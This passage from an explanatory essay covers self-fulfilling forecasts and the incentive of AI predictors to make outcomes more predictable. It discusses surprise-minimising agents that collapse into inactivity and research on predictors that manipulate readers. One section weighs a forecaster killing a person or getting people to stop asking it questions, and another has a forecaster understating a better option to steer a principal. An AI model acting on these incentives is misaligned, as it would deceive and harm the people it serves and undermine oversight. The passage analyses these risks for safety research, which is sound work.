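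The forecaster may also be able to change how many questions she answers. If the scorer adds a fixed baseline b to the log score of each question, her best report on each question stays the same, but an extra question with outcome uncertainty H adds b − H to her expected total. She therefore gains from every question whose uncertainty is below b. Without a baseline, no extra question can raise her expected total. If she receives her average score instead of the total, an extra question helps only if its uncertainty is below her average loss so far.

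The table applies the three methods to different sets of questions, all answered honestly.

| Questions | Summed log score | Average log score | Sum with 0.693 added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a chance of 0.9, five with a chance of 0.5 | −5.09 | −0.51 | 1.84 |
| Only the five with a chance of 0.9 | −1.63 | −0.33 | 1.84 |
| The original ten, and 90 more with a chance of 0.99 | −10.13 | −0.10 | 59.18 |
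| None | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the forecaster does best if nobody asks her anything. Under the average, she does best with one question whose answer is obvious. Under the sum with a baseline, she does best with as many obvious questions as possible, while coin tosses neither help nor hurt her.

Human forecasters already face a version of this choice. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone who wants a good average Brier score should skip uncertain questions even when she knows the exact probability. If her average loss is 0.09, she should answer only questions whose chance is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 worsens her average whichever way the question turns out. They found the opposite incentive, to answer uncertain questions too, on Metaculus, where at the time forecasters generally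 lost points only when they were both wrong and confident. One of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question.

These forecasters choose from a list that somebody else has written, but a forecaster with more influence could change the list. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that an oracle maximising its total accuracy would favour a rapid stream of easy queries, while one minimising its total inaccuracy would try to avoid questions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, notes that a model might manipulate the world to get easier questions later. Both incentives arise only if the system optimises its scores on future questions as well as the present one. *On the universal definition of intelligence*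 (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI agent rewarded for washing dirty clothes soils clean ones so that it can wash them again.

### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Several research groups have trained software agents with predictability as their only reward. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. During each episode (one play of a game, for example), the agent estimates how often each situation has occurred so far. Its reward at each moment is the logarithm of the probability that this estimate gives to the current situation, which is the log score of a forecaster who always predicts that things will look as they have before.

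In a small version of Tetris, the estimate records how often a block has occupied each of the board's 40 cells. If a cell has been empty 90 per cent of the time, the agent loses 0.105 when the cell is empty again and 2.303 when a block fills it. Falling pieces keep changing the board unless the player clears rows. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, although it was never rewarded for winning or clearing rows. The estimated entropy of its boards was 5.2, compared with 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for an agent rewarded for novelty.

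In other tests, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated human figure braced itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking agents jumped off. In the arcade game Carnival, the surprise-minimising agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen, and its estimated entropy was 107.7, against 130.8 for random play. In River Raid, however, its estimated entropy was 274.9, slightly higher than the 269.1 for random play.

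To get these results, Berseth and colleagues first had to stop agents from gaining by ending episodes early. In Doom, agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, they could lose quickly, with little entropy, by stacking pieces in a single tower. The reward in Tetris is never above zero, so losing the game prevented further negative rewards. Similarly, a forecaster judged by the sum of her log scores does best when she is asked no questions. Berseth and colleagues therefore fixed the length of episodes, made the Doom agents unable to die, and had a lost Tetris game restart within the same episode.

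Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues later tested the same reward in two simple grids (*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In *Butterflies*, butterflies move at random and an agent can catch them. In *Maze*, nothing moves except the agent, which has to find an exit. The surprise-minimising agent learned to catch the butterflies, which left fewer things moving, but in the maze it stood still. It again solved Tetris, but scored zero on the Atari road-crossing game Freeway. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), which uses the same two grids, describes the maze result as a collapse to any policy that stays still. The same reward can therefore produce skilled play or inactivity, depending on whether the environment becomes disorderly when left alone.

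Unlike a forecaster, these agents lose reward for regular change as well as irregular change, because the estimate in SMiRL does not take into account what happened a moment ago. For example, if a clock hand moves through twelve positions in order, a forecaster who has just seen it can predict its next position with certainty and would score zero, the maximum. An estimate based only on how often the hand has been in each position would score about −ln 12, or −2.48, at every step. SMiRL is therefore better evidence about agents that try to hold the world still than about agents that try to make it predictable.

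Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, separated these aims in a world with two rooms. One room is empty and the other holds two moving particles, which stop when the agent tags them. The agent sees only the area around it. When rewarded for low surprise in its observations, it often hid in the empty room. When rewarded for certainty about where the particles were, it found and watched them but did not stop them. When rewarded for low entropy in everything it believed over the whole episode, it found the particles and stopped them.

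Rhinehart and colleagues show that seeking certainty about the hidden state is the same as maximising expected information gain, so the agent that watched the particles was learning more. The agent that tagged them was both learning and suppressing change. Each objective corresponds to a different question for a forecaster, such as "What will you see next?" or "Where are the particles now?", and the choice of question determined whether the agent avoided, studied or stopped the particles.

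Surprise minimisation also has milder uses. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the usual reward of an agent in a simulated energy market, and reports that energy use became more consistent over the simulation. Whether this is a benefit depends on the burden it places on the people whose use becomes more regular, which the SMiRL term does not measure.

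The most direct test with language models is a single-author preprint, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing the task. The agents also predicted their next observation and received a small extra reward whenever their accuracy rose from one step to the next. Performance collapsed in all eleven runs that kept the extra reward under the standard training method. On ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfectly accurate, but they completed almost none of their tasks.

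The extra reward could add at most 0.1 over a whole episode, far less than the 10 for success. Wang traces the collapse to a step in which the training method compares several attempts and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. When every attempt fails, most of the remaining spread comes from the predictions, and the division magnifies it to full size. Extra rewards with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with final success rates of 1 per cent or less. Without the division, success returned to the level of agents that received no prediction reward. The agents found a predictable situation, but the training method made their incentive to stay there strong.

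### The dark room

Neuroscientists had encountered this problem before these experiments. Under Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low. Critics asked why, in that case, animals do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing would happen to surprise them.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution and development have built animals to expect food, movement and company. Such an animal finds an hour in a dark room very surprising and will leave, while only a creature adapted to dark rooms would be content to stay.

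Suppose a creature has fixed expectations of being in the garden with probability 0.5, the kitchen with 0.3, the bedroom with 0.15 and a dark cellar with 0.05. Its surprise in each place is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Its surprise is 3.00 at every moment it stays in the cellar but would average 1.14 if it divided its time exactly as it expects, so it has a good reason to leave.

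But staying in the garden all the time gives a loss of only 0.69. A creature with fixed expectations does best by always being where it most expects to be, just as the forecaster who had committed herself to 0.7 did best by making the event certain. The reply therefore explains why a creature would avoid a dark room, but it doesn't fully explain why the creature would move around.

Friston's followers have an answer to this too. In active inference, the theory of action that grew out of the free-energy principle, an agent also tries to match the whole distribution of what it observes to the distribution it expects. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) attributes exploratory behaviour to this matching term. The creature then does best by fulfilling the forecast evolution gave it, spending half its time in the garden and a twentieth in the cellar.

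The reply does not solve the problem for a forecaster who writes her own forecasts. She can forecast that she will sit in the cellar, then sit there, and her forecast error is zero. The SMiRL agents were in a similar position because they estimated what was normal afresh in every episode. Berseth and colleagues also tried giving the agent expectations in advance, by starting the estimate with pictures of Tetris boards that formed a box or a checkerboard. The agent then arranged its pieces into similar patterns.

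Built-in expectations can therefore keep an agent out of the dark room, but somebody has to choose them, and that means deciding which outcomes to bring about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes this objection to rewarding a predictor for desirable outcomes, because the reward would turn the predictor into an agent that pursues goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* raises the possibility that human evolution favoured those who left the dark room, but says that nobody yet knows whether this is right. An AI system has no such history unless its training provides a substitute.

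### Are dead people easier to predict?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that, in the extreme case, a model that seeks accurate predictions could steer towards very stable worlds. These are not generally good worlds, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". Hudson repeats the point as a possible existential risk. Rubi and Johannes, writing slightly earlier, suggest that all humans may be dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence in the most predictable worlds.

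Whether the claim is true depends on the questions. Suppose a forecaster must predict where a woman will be at noon on each day of next year, and each day she is equally likely to be in any of ten places. The total outcome uncertainty is 365 × ln 10, or about 840. It would fall to almost nothing if she died, but also if she went to prison or took a job that kept her at the same desk every noon.

The gain from killing her is different for other questions. If the question is whether she will be alive in a year, and the chance is 0.99, the most a forecaster can gain by killing her is 0.056 under the log score. Better medical care that raised the chance to 0.999 would gain 0.048. Her death makes no difference to earthquake forecasts, and it makes questions about her estate or a police investigation harder to forecast. Berseth and colleagues similarly note that their agents' behaviour depends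 strongly on what the designer includes in the description of the world.

The claim also assumes that the questions continue after the people are gone. Suppose the forecaster predicts every word the woman writes. Under a summed log score, each word adds a loss, so her death ends the losses. If a generous baseline makes the scores mostly positive, her death ends the gains instead, and the forecaster has a reason to keep her alive and writing in clichés. The Doom agents tried to end the episode early when dying would end it, whereas the figure on the cliff stayed on its feet because falling was surprising.

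A forecaster with a summed log score can reach a perfect total without killing anyone if its users stop asking questions, which it might achieve by annoying them. Threatening to shut it down does not deter it, because it loses no more points once it stops answering questions.

A baseline restores the deterrent, though perhaps only weakly. Suppose each of the 365 noon questions has a baseline of 3. If the forecaster leaves the woman alone, its expected total score is 365 × (3 − 2.30), or about 255. If it kills her and the questions continue, it scores 1,095. If it fails and the operators switch it off at once, it scores nothing. The attempt therefore raises its expected score if the chance of success is above 0.23. But the forecaster would also score 1,095 by getting her the desk job, which is much less risky.

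That alternative is the main weakness of the claim as a prediction of what a forecaster would do. As with the employee's project, the forecaster would take the easiest route to certainty. Killing people is rarely the easiest, and an attempt to kill many people would make most questions much harder to answer while it lasted. The argument is strongest for a single, highly detailed prediction about the distant future, such as the full text of a newspaper fifty years from now. A turbulent transition would not lower that forecast's score, and the gain from a simpler world could be thousands of times larger than on any yes/no question.

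A forecaster that can act only by publishing forecasts needs its readers to cooperate, and they would not carry out a plan that the forecast shows ending in disaster. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the forecaster therefore has a reason to look for predictable futures that seem good to readers, who are poor judges of distant and complicated outcomes. A forecast also does not have to seem good to everyone to come true. Each shareholder who reads that a price will fall is better off selling, which pushes the price down. Rubi and Johannes are a little more optimistic. They argue that the future only has to look good enough for readers to go along with it, so the forecaster has no reason to keep improving how it looks by making the future itself worse.

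Milder forms of the same influence require much less power. A forecaster whose advice shapes school timetables, shop opening hours or delivery routes would score better with every change that made people's days more alike, and few of those changes would look harmful to the people who approved them.

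## When a trained predictor would act on the incentive

Grading an AI predictor with a scoring rule does not by itself make it reason that more predictable outcomes would get it a better score, as an employee might reason about her bonus. The score affects the model only through the changes that training makes to its parameters, the numbers inside the model. Many training methods calculate those changes without counting what the model could gain by changing the world.

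In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, revealed if the learner would come to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does so. The convexity proof shows that under a strictly proper rule, the incentive to make an event more predictable is present for any forecaster who can affect the event, but it does not show that a given training method would reveal that incentive.

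### Why ordinary training gives no credit for influence

Suppose developers train a model on questions about elections that took place years ago. For each question the model gives a probability p, and the training program looks up the result y, which is 1 or 0. Under the Brier score, the program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with p:

slope = 2(y − p)

If the event happened, the slope is positive and the program adjusts the parameters to raise p. If it did not, the program lowers p. Averaged over many questions with the same chance q, these adjustments make the model settle at p = q, where its expected score is highest. The model's outputs during training cannot change who won, so it is never rewarded for influencing an election.

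When the events are still undecided and people read the forecasts, the calculation changes. Take the earlier example, in which a published forecast p leads to a chance of f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p. The expected Brier score now depends on p in two ways, and its full slope is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

The first term is what the forecaster gains by correcting her error, and the second is what she gains by moving the event.

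| Forecast | Resulting chance | Slope from correcting the error | Slope from influence | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | −0.28 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

Ordinary training uses only the error column, even on live events. Once the result is known, the program treats it as fixed and computes how a different forecast would have scored against it. The model therefore stops at 0.70, the accurate forecast, although 0.85 would score better. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome distribution, meaning that the program differentiates as if the distribution were constant, whether or not it is.

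A model trained on past events cannot influence their outcomes, so no training method can reward it for doing so. A model trained on live events can influence outcomes, and only the choice of training method keeps that influence from being rewarded. A developer who changes the method may therefore remove this protection without noticing.

### Four ways round the protection

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to use its influence although nobody set out to train it to.

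One way a predictor could come to act on the incentive is through search. A chess program chooses a move by working out what would follow from each option, and a predictor could likewise compare candidate forecasts and publish the one with the highest expected score. Developers might build this in, or a model might learn to do it. Search leads to manipulation only if the predictor's estimate for each candidate includes that candidate's own effect on the event. A search that first settles on a 0.7 chance and then compares candidates against it will choose 0.7, while one that accounts for how publishing 0.85 would change that chance will choose 0.85.

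Oesterheld and colleagues express the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast p and wants it to score well against q, while the other chooses q and wants it to match f(p). If they choose simultaneously, one of them can gain by changing only her own choice unless p is a fixed point of f. If the forecaster moves first and knows that the other will respond, she picks the forecast that will score best, even if it is inaccurate. So even a predictor that searches for the best-scoring forecast will be honest if it treats the event as unaffected by its forecast.

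It is harder to rule out that a model trained on historical data would act on the incentive once deployed. Two models trained on the same old elections could learn different rules, one to report the chance of each event and the other to give whichever answer will score best. Both rules give the same answers on old elections, so no training example distinguishes the models. After deployment the answers differ, and in the example above the first model publishes 0.70 and the second 0.85.

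A trained predictor would act on the incentive only if it had learned something that amounts to pursuing the score and recognised that its answers now reach people who react to them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a learned model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training set the right incentives. The past-data argument doesn't rule this out, because training on past data rewards a model that pursues the score and one that only predicts equally. Equal reward is also no reason to expect the score-seeking model, and the scoring rule doesn't determine which of the two training is more likely to produce. A habit of manipulation might also persist after the incentive is removed, since in Hudson's toy experiment removing the incentive was not the most effective way to train manipulation out of a model.

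Hudson's list also includes training by something other than gradients, but the important distinction is whether training credits an answer for its influence on the event. Policy gradient methods, a type of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), use gradients and still credit this influence, because each answer's average score includes its effect on the event. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the score that each answer earns, also credits it. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that both would lead to the best-scoring forecast instead of the accurate one.

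A system that learns in this way needs enough trials to detect the difference. In the example, a forecast of 0.85 beats 0.70 by 0.009 on average, while single scores vary much more. The gap would reach twice its standard error after about 6,300 trials of each forecast. If the chance moves 90 per cent of the way to the forecast instead of 30, announcing certainty beats the honest forecast by 0.18 on average, and about eight trials of each would be enough.

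The remaining route is selection among models, which doesn't require a predictor to search or to understand its situation. Developers train several models, let each one influence its own events, and keep those with the best scores. A model that happens to exaggerate is kept because its events were easier to predict. This works only if the models differ and the scores come from events that each model has affected. Scores on old elections don't meet the second condition. Hudson adds that economic competition is another source of this pressure, and one can imagine clients moving to whichever forecasting firm has the best record.

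### Testing selection: Krueger, Maharaj and Leike

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selection using population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then makes small random changes to the learners' training settings.

In the simplest test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its loss is its squared error, so the best prediction for each number is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's whole variance from the expected loss one step later. A learner that looked ahead would therefore make the worse prediction whenever that variance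 was above 0.25. The incentive here is purely to make the first number more predictable, because its average stays at zero and only its spread changes.

Learners that used ordinary gradient training almost never acted on the incentive. Under population-based training with the same loss function, they often did, and more often when the population was large and selection was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that is already benefiting from its own bad predictions, and frequent selection gives it more chances to spread.

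A second test replaced prediction with a game in which each agent plays against its previous self and chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to learn only from their immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Agents given ordinary training defected, but those trained in large populations with selection often cooperated.

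Selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, which looks too soon for a long-term benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until one defects. The defector immediately gains half a point, because it still benefits from its earlier cooperation, and the selection step copies it. One step later, its own defection leaves it with the lowest score, and it is replaced. A learner that is doing well is likely to have cooperated one step earlier, and selection acts on this correlation.

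Q-learning exploited a similar correlation without any selection, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time. But Krueger and colleagues started these agents with one invented memory and a favourable first state, and without this help the agents always defected. The result shows that an agent set to ignore the future can still behave as if it cared about it, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in practice.

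They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. This restored near-normal behaviour in both tests, except that cooperation still reached 20 per cent in places with ten learners and selection at every step.

Their last experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in any topic the site showed them, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks. Selection made them accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left, which makes clicks easier to predict.

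Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate and reduced them among weaker ones, so a weak predictor that passes a test for them may fail it after it improves. Context swapping did not help in this simulation, perhaps because the copies of the site soon had different readers, and a recommender trained on one group of readers was poorly suited to another. Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". It is good evidence that changing the training procedure can matter, but weak evidence about any real news site.

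Some later researchers have tried to detect such effects, and others to exploit them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting changes that a model's own predictions cause in a stream of data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that a learner should anticipate its effect on the data, because a model that only adapts to that effect can perform very badly. Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep that anticipation out of training, but a developer who cares only about accuracy has every reason to include it. The predictor would then be exposed to the incentive by design rather than by accident.

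### Learning and steering

Companies that run large recommendation systems already use something like selection. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways a firm can make its predictions more accurate. It can learn, by fitting the data it already has, or steer, by changing people so that new data fit its model better.

A new model's loss is its loss on the old data plus the change in that loss once the firm deploys it. In the running example, the firm's old model might forecast 0.70 and a new one 0.85.

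| Model's forecast | Expected loss on the old data | Expected loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.85 | 0.2325 | 0.2010 |

A firm that compares the two models on its old data keeps the one that forecasts 0.70. If it instead runs an A/B test, giving each model to a separate random group of customers, it keeps the one that forecasts 0.85, because deploying that model has changed the customers in its group. Hardt and colleagues therefore classify training on historical data as learning, and selection by randomised experiment as a form of optimisation that allows steering. A firm that trains all its models on past data can still steer if it chooses among them by testing them on live users.

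Hardt and colleagues prove that the firm's gain from steering people is limited by its performative power, which they define as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause with any model available to it. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because users would leave rather than adapt. One of their examples is a video platform that rewards creators for consistency so that the creators' audiences become easier to predict.

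Evidence from real platforms shows that they can influence people, but not that they steer them towards predictability. Hardt and colleagues propose estimating a lower limit on a platform's power from how much an item's position on the screen affects the number of people who choose it. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a recommender's suggestions narrowed over time. Steering users towards predictable behaviour would produce that pattern, but so would getting better at learning what each person likes. Krueger and colleagues also cite Flaxman and Goel's study of 50,000 American internet users. People who used social media and search engines more saw more opposing views but were also further apart ideologically, so even the direction of the effect depends on what one measures.

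### Retraining and fixed points

When a model's forecasts go wrong because people have reacted to them, the usual response is to retrain it on the new data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) depicts this as a cycle in which the deployed model's predictions change the environment and the next model is trained on data from that environment. If each new model fits the latest data perfectly, each forecast equals the chance that the previous forecast produced. In the running example, the forecasts start at 0.85, move to 0.745, 0.714, 0.704 and 0.701, and converge to the accurate 0.70.

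Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure converges quickly if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. In Alice's promotion example, a credence of 0.2 leads to one of 0.8, which leads back to 0.2. If she moved only slightly towards the resulting chance each time, as gradient training does, she would reach 0.5.

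When there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank run example, which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, retraining that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1, and retraining that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than having a forecaster choose among the fixed points, because the result depends on an accidental starting point and doesn't serve any goal.

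They reach a similar conclusion by considering regret, the amount by which a forecaster's total score falls short of what better forecasts would have earned. If we score the alternative forecasts on the outcomes that followed her actual reports, her average regret vanishes exactly when her forecast errors do. If we score them on the outcomes they would have caused, she can avoid regret only by using her influence.

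Retraining can even make events less predictable. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the chance of default is 0.15 at the normal rate, and a forecast of p raises it to 0.15 + 0.5p. A model trained on loans at the normal rate forecasts 0.15, and the chance rises to 0.225. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 0.225, then 0.263, and eventually 0.30. The outcome uncertainty under the Brier score rises from 0.128 to 0.21.

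A forecaster that used its influence would announce that nobody will default. The applicants would then pay the normal rate, 15 per cent of them would default, and the forecaster's expected loss would be 0.15 instead of 0.21. The forecast would be wrong, but the applicants would be better off than under an honest one.

### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learner can always find valid forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. The forecasts may be partly random, and "valid" means that they satisfy a form of calibration. They must match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of cases. The result holds even if the reaction changes abruptly, as in the epidemic where a forecast above one half leads the government to prevent the wave.

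A forecaster there could announce 49 per cent half of the time and 51 per cent the other half. A wave follows every forecast of 49 per cent and none follows a forecast of 51. Over many epidemics, the average forecast is 50 per cent and half of the epidemics have a wave, so a test that hardly distinguishes 49 from 51 detects no error. Each forecast is still badly wrong, as anyone who sorts the record by the number announced will notice. The guarantee doesn't rule out errors that the tests it covers can't detect.

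Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass every such test and still have the worst possible loss. Suppose that a forecast of p gives the event a probability of 0.05 + 0.9p. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and repeated retraining converges to it. The expected Brier loss there is 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected loss of only 0.05. Retraining makes the event as unpredictable as possible in this case, so it has no general tendency to make outcomes predictable.

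Perdomo sees this as a weakness of calibration as a goal, because the forecaster could have performed better by steering outcomes. Someone who worries about manipulation would see it as a strength. Perdomo also points out that outcomes under such a forecaster look exactly as if it had no influence. An observer who has only the record of forecasts and results would take the forecaster for a very good predictor.

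### Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, people argue over whether a machine that predicts whatever its owners ask will manipulate them. An intern says that several self-fulfilling answers may exist and that the machine must somehow choose one. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers towards what people have observed, unlike a system trained by reinforcement learning, which pursues reward. Demski has since said that he does not fully endorse any of the characters.

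In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that a trained predictor would not look for self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that device like any other object. To choose an answer for its effects, the predictor would have to know its answer while still working it out. Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models, and that a model that uses the same machinery to predict and to represent itself is simpler than one with separate machinery for each. They did not settle the question, which matters for how a predictor generalises from historical data, because a predictor that does not recognise itself in the world has no reason to exploit its influence.

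Demski's own reply to Maxwell applies whatever information the machine has. Suppose someone often asks the machine what she is going to do, and often does what it predicts. Her behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make her more regular still, even though neither is trying to make her life predictable.

This can happen quickly. Suppose that a woman cycles to work on 60 per cent of days and drives on the rest. Each morning she asks an assistant three times which she will do, and she follows the majority of its answers. Each time, the assistant answers "cycle" with the probability p that it has learned from her recent behaviour, so the majority answer is "cycle" with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.6, she cycles on 64.8 per cent of days. After the assistant has learned that, she cycles on 71.6 per cent, and after three more rounds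 on 97 per cent. If she had started by cycling on 40 per cent of days, she would have ended up driving nearly every day.

A probability of one half is also a fixed point here, but an unstable one. If the assistant's probability is slightly above one half, her actual chance of cycling is higher still, so retraining moves both further from one half. Retraining does not itself favor predictable outcomes, but the way people react can make them the only stable fixed points.

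A shop can drift in the same way with no one following any advice. Suppose customers want 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the other half, and the manager orders the average of past sales. If she first orders 100, she sells 80 or 100, and the average falls to 90. She then orders 90, then 85, and in time she orders and sells 80 every day. Her sales forecast is now perfect, but on half of all days customers want 40 more loaves than she has. A stop-gradient would not have helped, because her method never gave her credit for influencing sales.

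Demski adds that a predictor that partly anticipates the drift will jump ahead, so more of the movement towards a fixed point happens inside the predictor and less through repeated interactions with the user. This blurs the line between a predictor that searches for self-fulfilling answers and one that reaches them by accident.

### Language models that forecast

Developers can train a language model to forecast by asking it questions that have already resolved. The past-data argument then applies in full, even to reinforcement learning, which would reward influence on outcomes if the model had any. A model that earns a Brier score for its answers about last year's elections cannot change who won. The remaining risk is that the model generalises badly once its answers can affect outcomes.

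A trained predictor is more likely to act on the incentive if developers reward it on open questions and publish its answers before those questions resolve. Training on the gradient of the log score for the eventual result ignores the forecast's influence on that result, but reinforcement learning with the score as the reward takes it into account. A weak influence takes thousands of trials to detect, which a popular system might supply. Keeping the forecasts private until the questions resolve would remove any influence they have through their readers, but a model that can also send messages or place orders could still affect the events directly.

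The experiments so far do not show whether any language model has made the events it forecasts more predictable. Krueger and colleagues used very small learners, and Wang's language-model agents predicted only their own next observation in a simulated household. An operator could look for the effect by publishing a random half of a model's forecasts and withholding the rest. If the model forecasts 0.85 for events that would have a 0.70 chance without publication, and publication raises that chance to 0.745, then with about 800 such events in each half, the expected difference in how often they happen would be twice its standard error.

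This test would detect influence from any cause, including readers who have formed regular habits on their own. To find out whether training had caused the model to exaggerate, the operator would also need to compare its forecasts with those of a second model, trained only on resolved questions, for the same events.

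## Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

A published forecast affects an event mostly through what its readers do about it. If the main reaction is a decision by the principal, he can ask for a separate forecast for each option, such as what happens if he chooses A and what happens if he chooses B. The forecast for A is conditional on his choosing A, so his reaction to it cannot make it wrong.

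Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to every patient whose forecast chance of dying is above 0.7. One type of patient has a 0.9 chance of dying without extra care and a 0.2 chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because a forecast of 0.7 or less leaves the chance at 0.9 and any higher forecast lowers it to 0.2. Gradient training would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 0.7, the highest number that does not trigger extra care. With that forecast, the expected Brier loss is 0.13 and nine in ten of these patients die.

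Conditional forecasts of 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it are accurate whatever the hospital decides. Boeken and colleagues call the target of such a forecast "forecast-invariant", meaning that the announced forecast doesn't change the chance of the outcome given the action. In their epidemic example, every ordinary forecast is wrong, but conditional forecasts are easy because a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it.

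The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. A patient who reads that she has a 0.9 chance of dying without extra care may stop eating, which changes the chance even though the hospital's decision is the same. Boeken and colleagues concede that this assumption, forecast-invariance, may be hard to justify in practice. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant but does not say what he would order, so the forecaster can still influence the outcome through his choice of dish.

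### Steering the choice of action

Even when accurate conditional forecasts exist, the forecaster may have a reason not to give them. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) shows this with an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt to the Brier score. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The principal wants success, so he takes the action with the higher forecast and scores the forecaster on that action alone.

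| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |

By understating action 1's chance of success, the forecaster halves the principal's chance of success and improves her own expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19. Her forecast for action 2 is accurate, and her false forecast for action 1 is never tested because the principal doesn't take that action. Her expected log score also improves, from −0.693 to −0.562.

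This is the same incentive towards predictable outcomes, now acting through the principal's choice. With two actions and a symmetric rule, the forecaster gains by steering him to the worse action exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 1. She would be honest about treatments that succeed with chances 0.9 and 0.7, but if the chances were 0.3 and 0.1 she would talk down the better one. The hospital's patients survive with chance 0.8 if they get extra care and 0.1 if they don't, which also add up to less than 1. If she forecasts honestly, the hospital gives extra care and her expected score is −0.16. If she claims that extra care would raise the chance of dying above 0.9, the hospital withholds it and her expected score is −0.09.

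A longer list of actions gives the forecaster more to choose from. Suppose the principal in the first example also considers a third action, which is certain to fail. The forecaster can report zero for the first two actions and 0.01 for the third. The principal then takes the third action, it fails, and she loses only 0.0001.

A forecast can also make outcomes more predictable when no single person makes the decision. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster who announces a terrible jam on Route A sends all the drivers to Route B, where her forecast is accurate.

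### Two impossibility results

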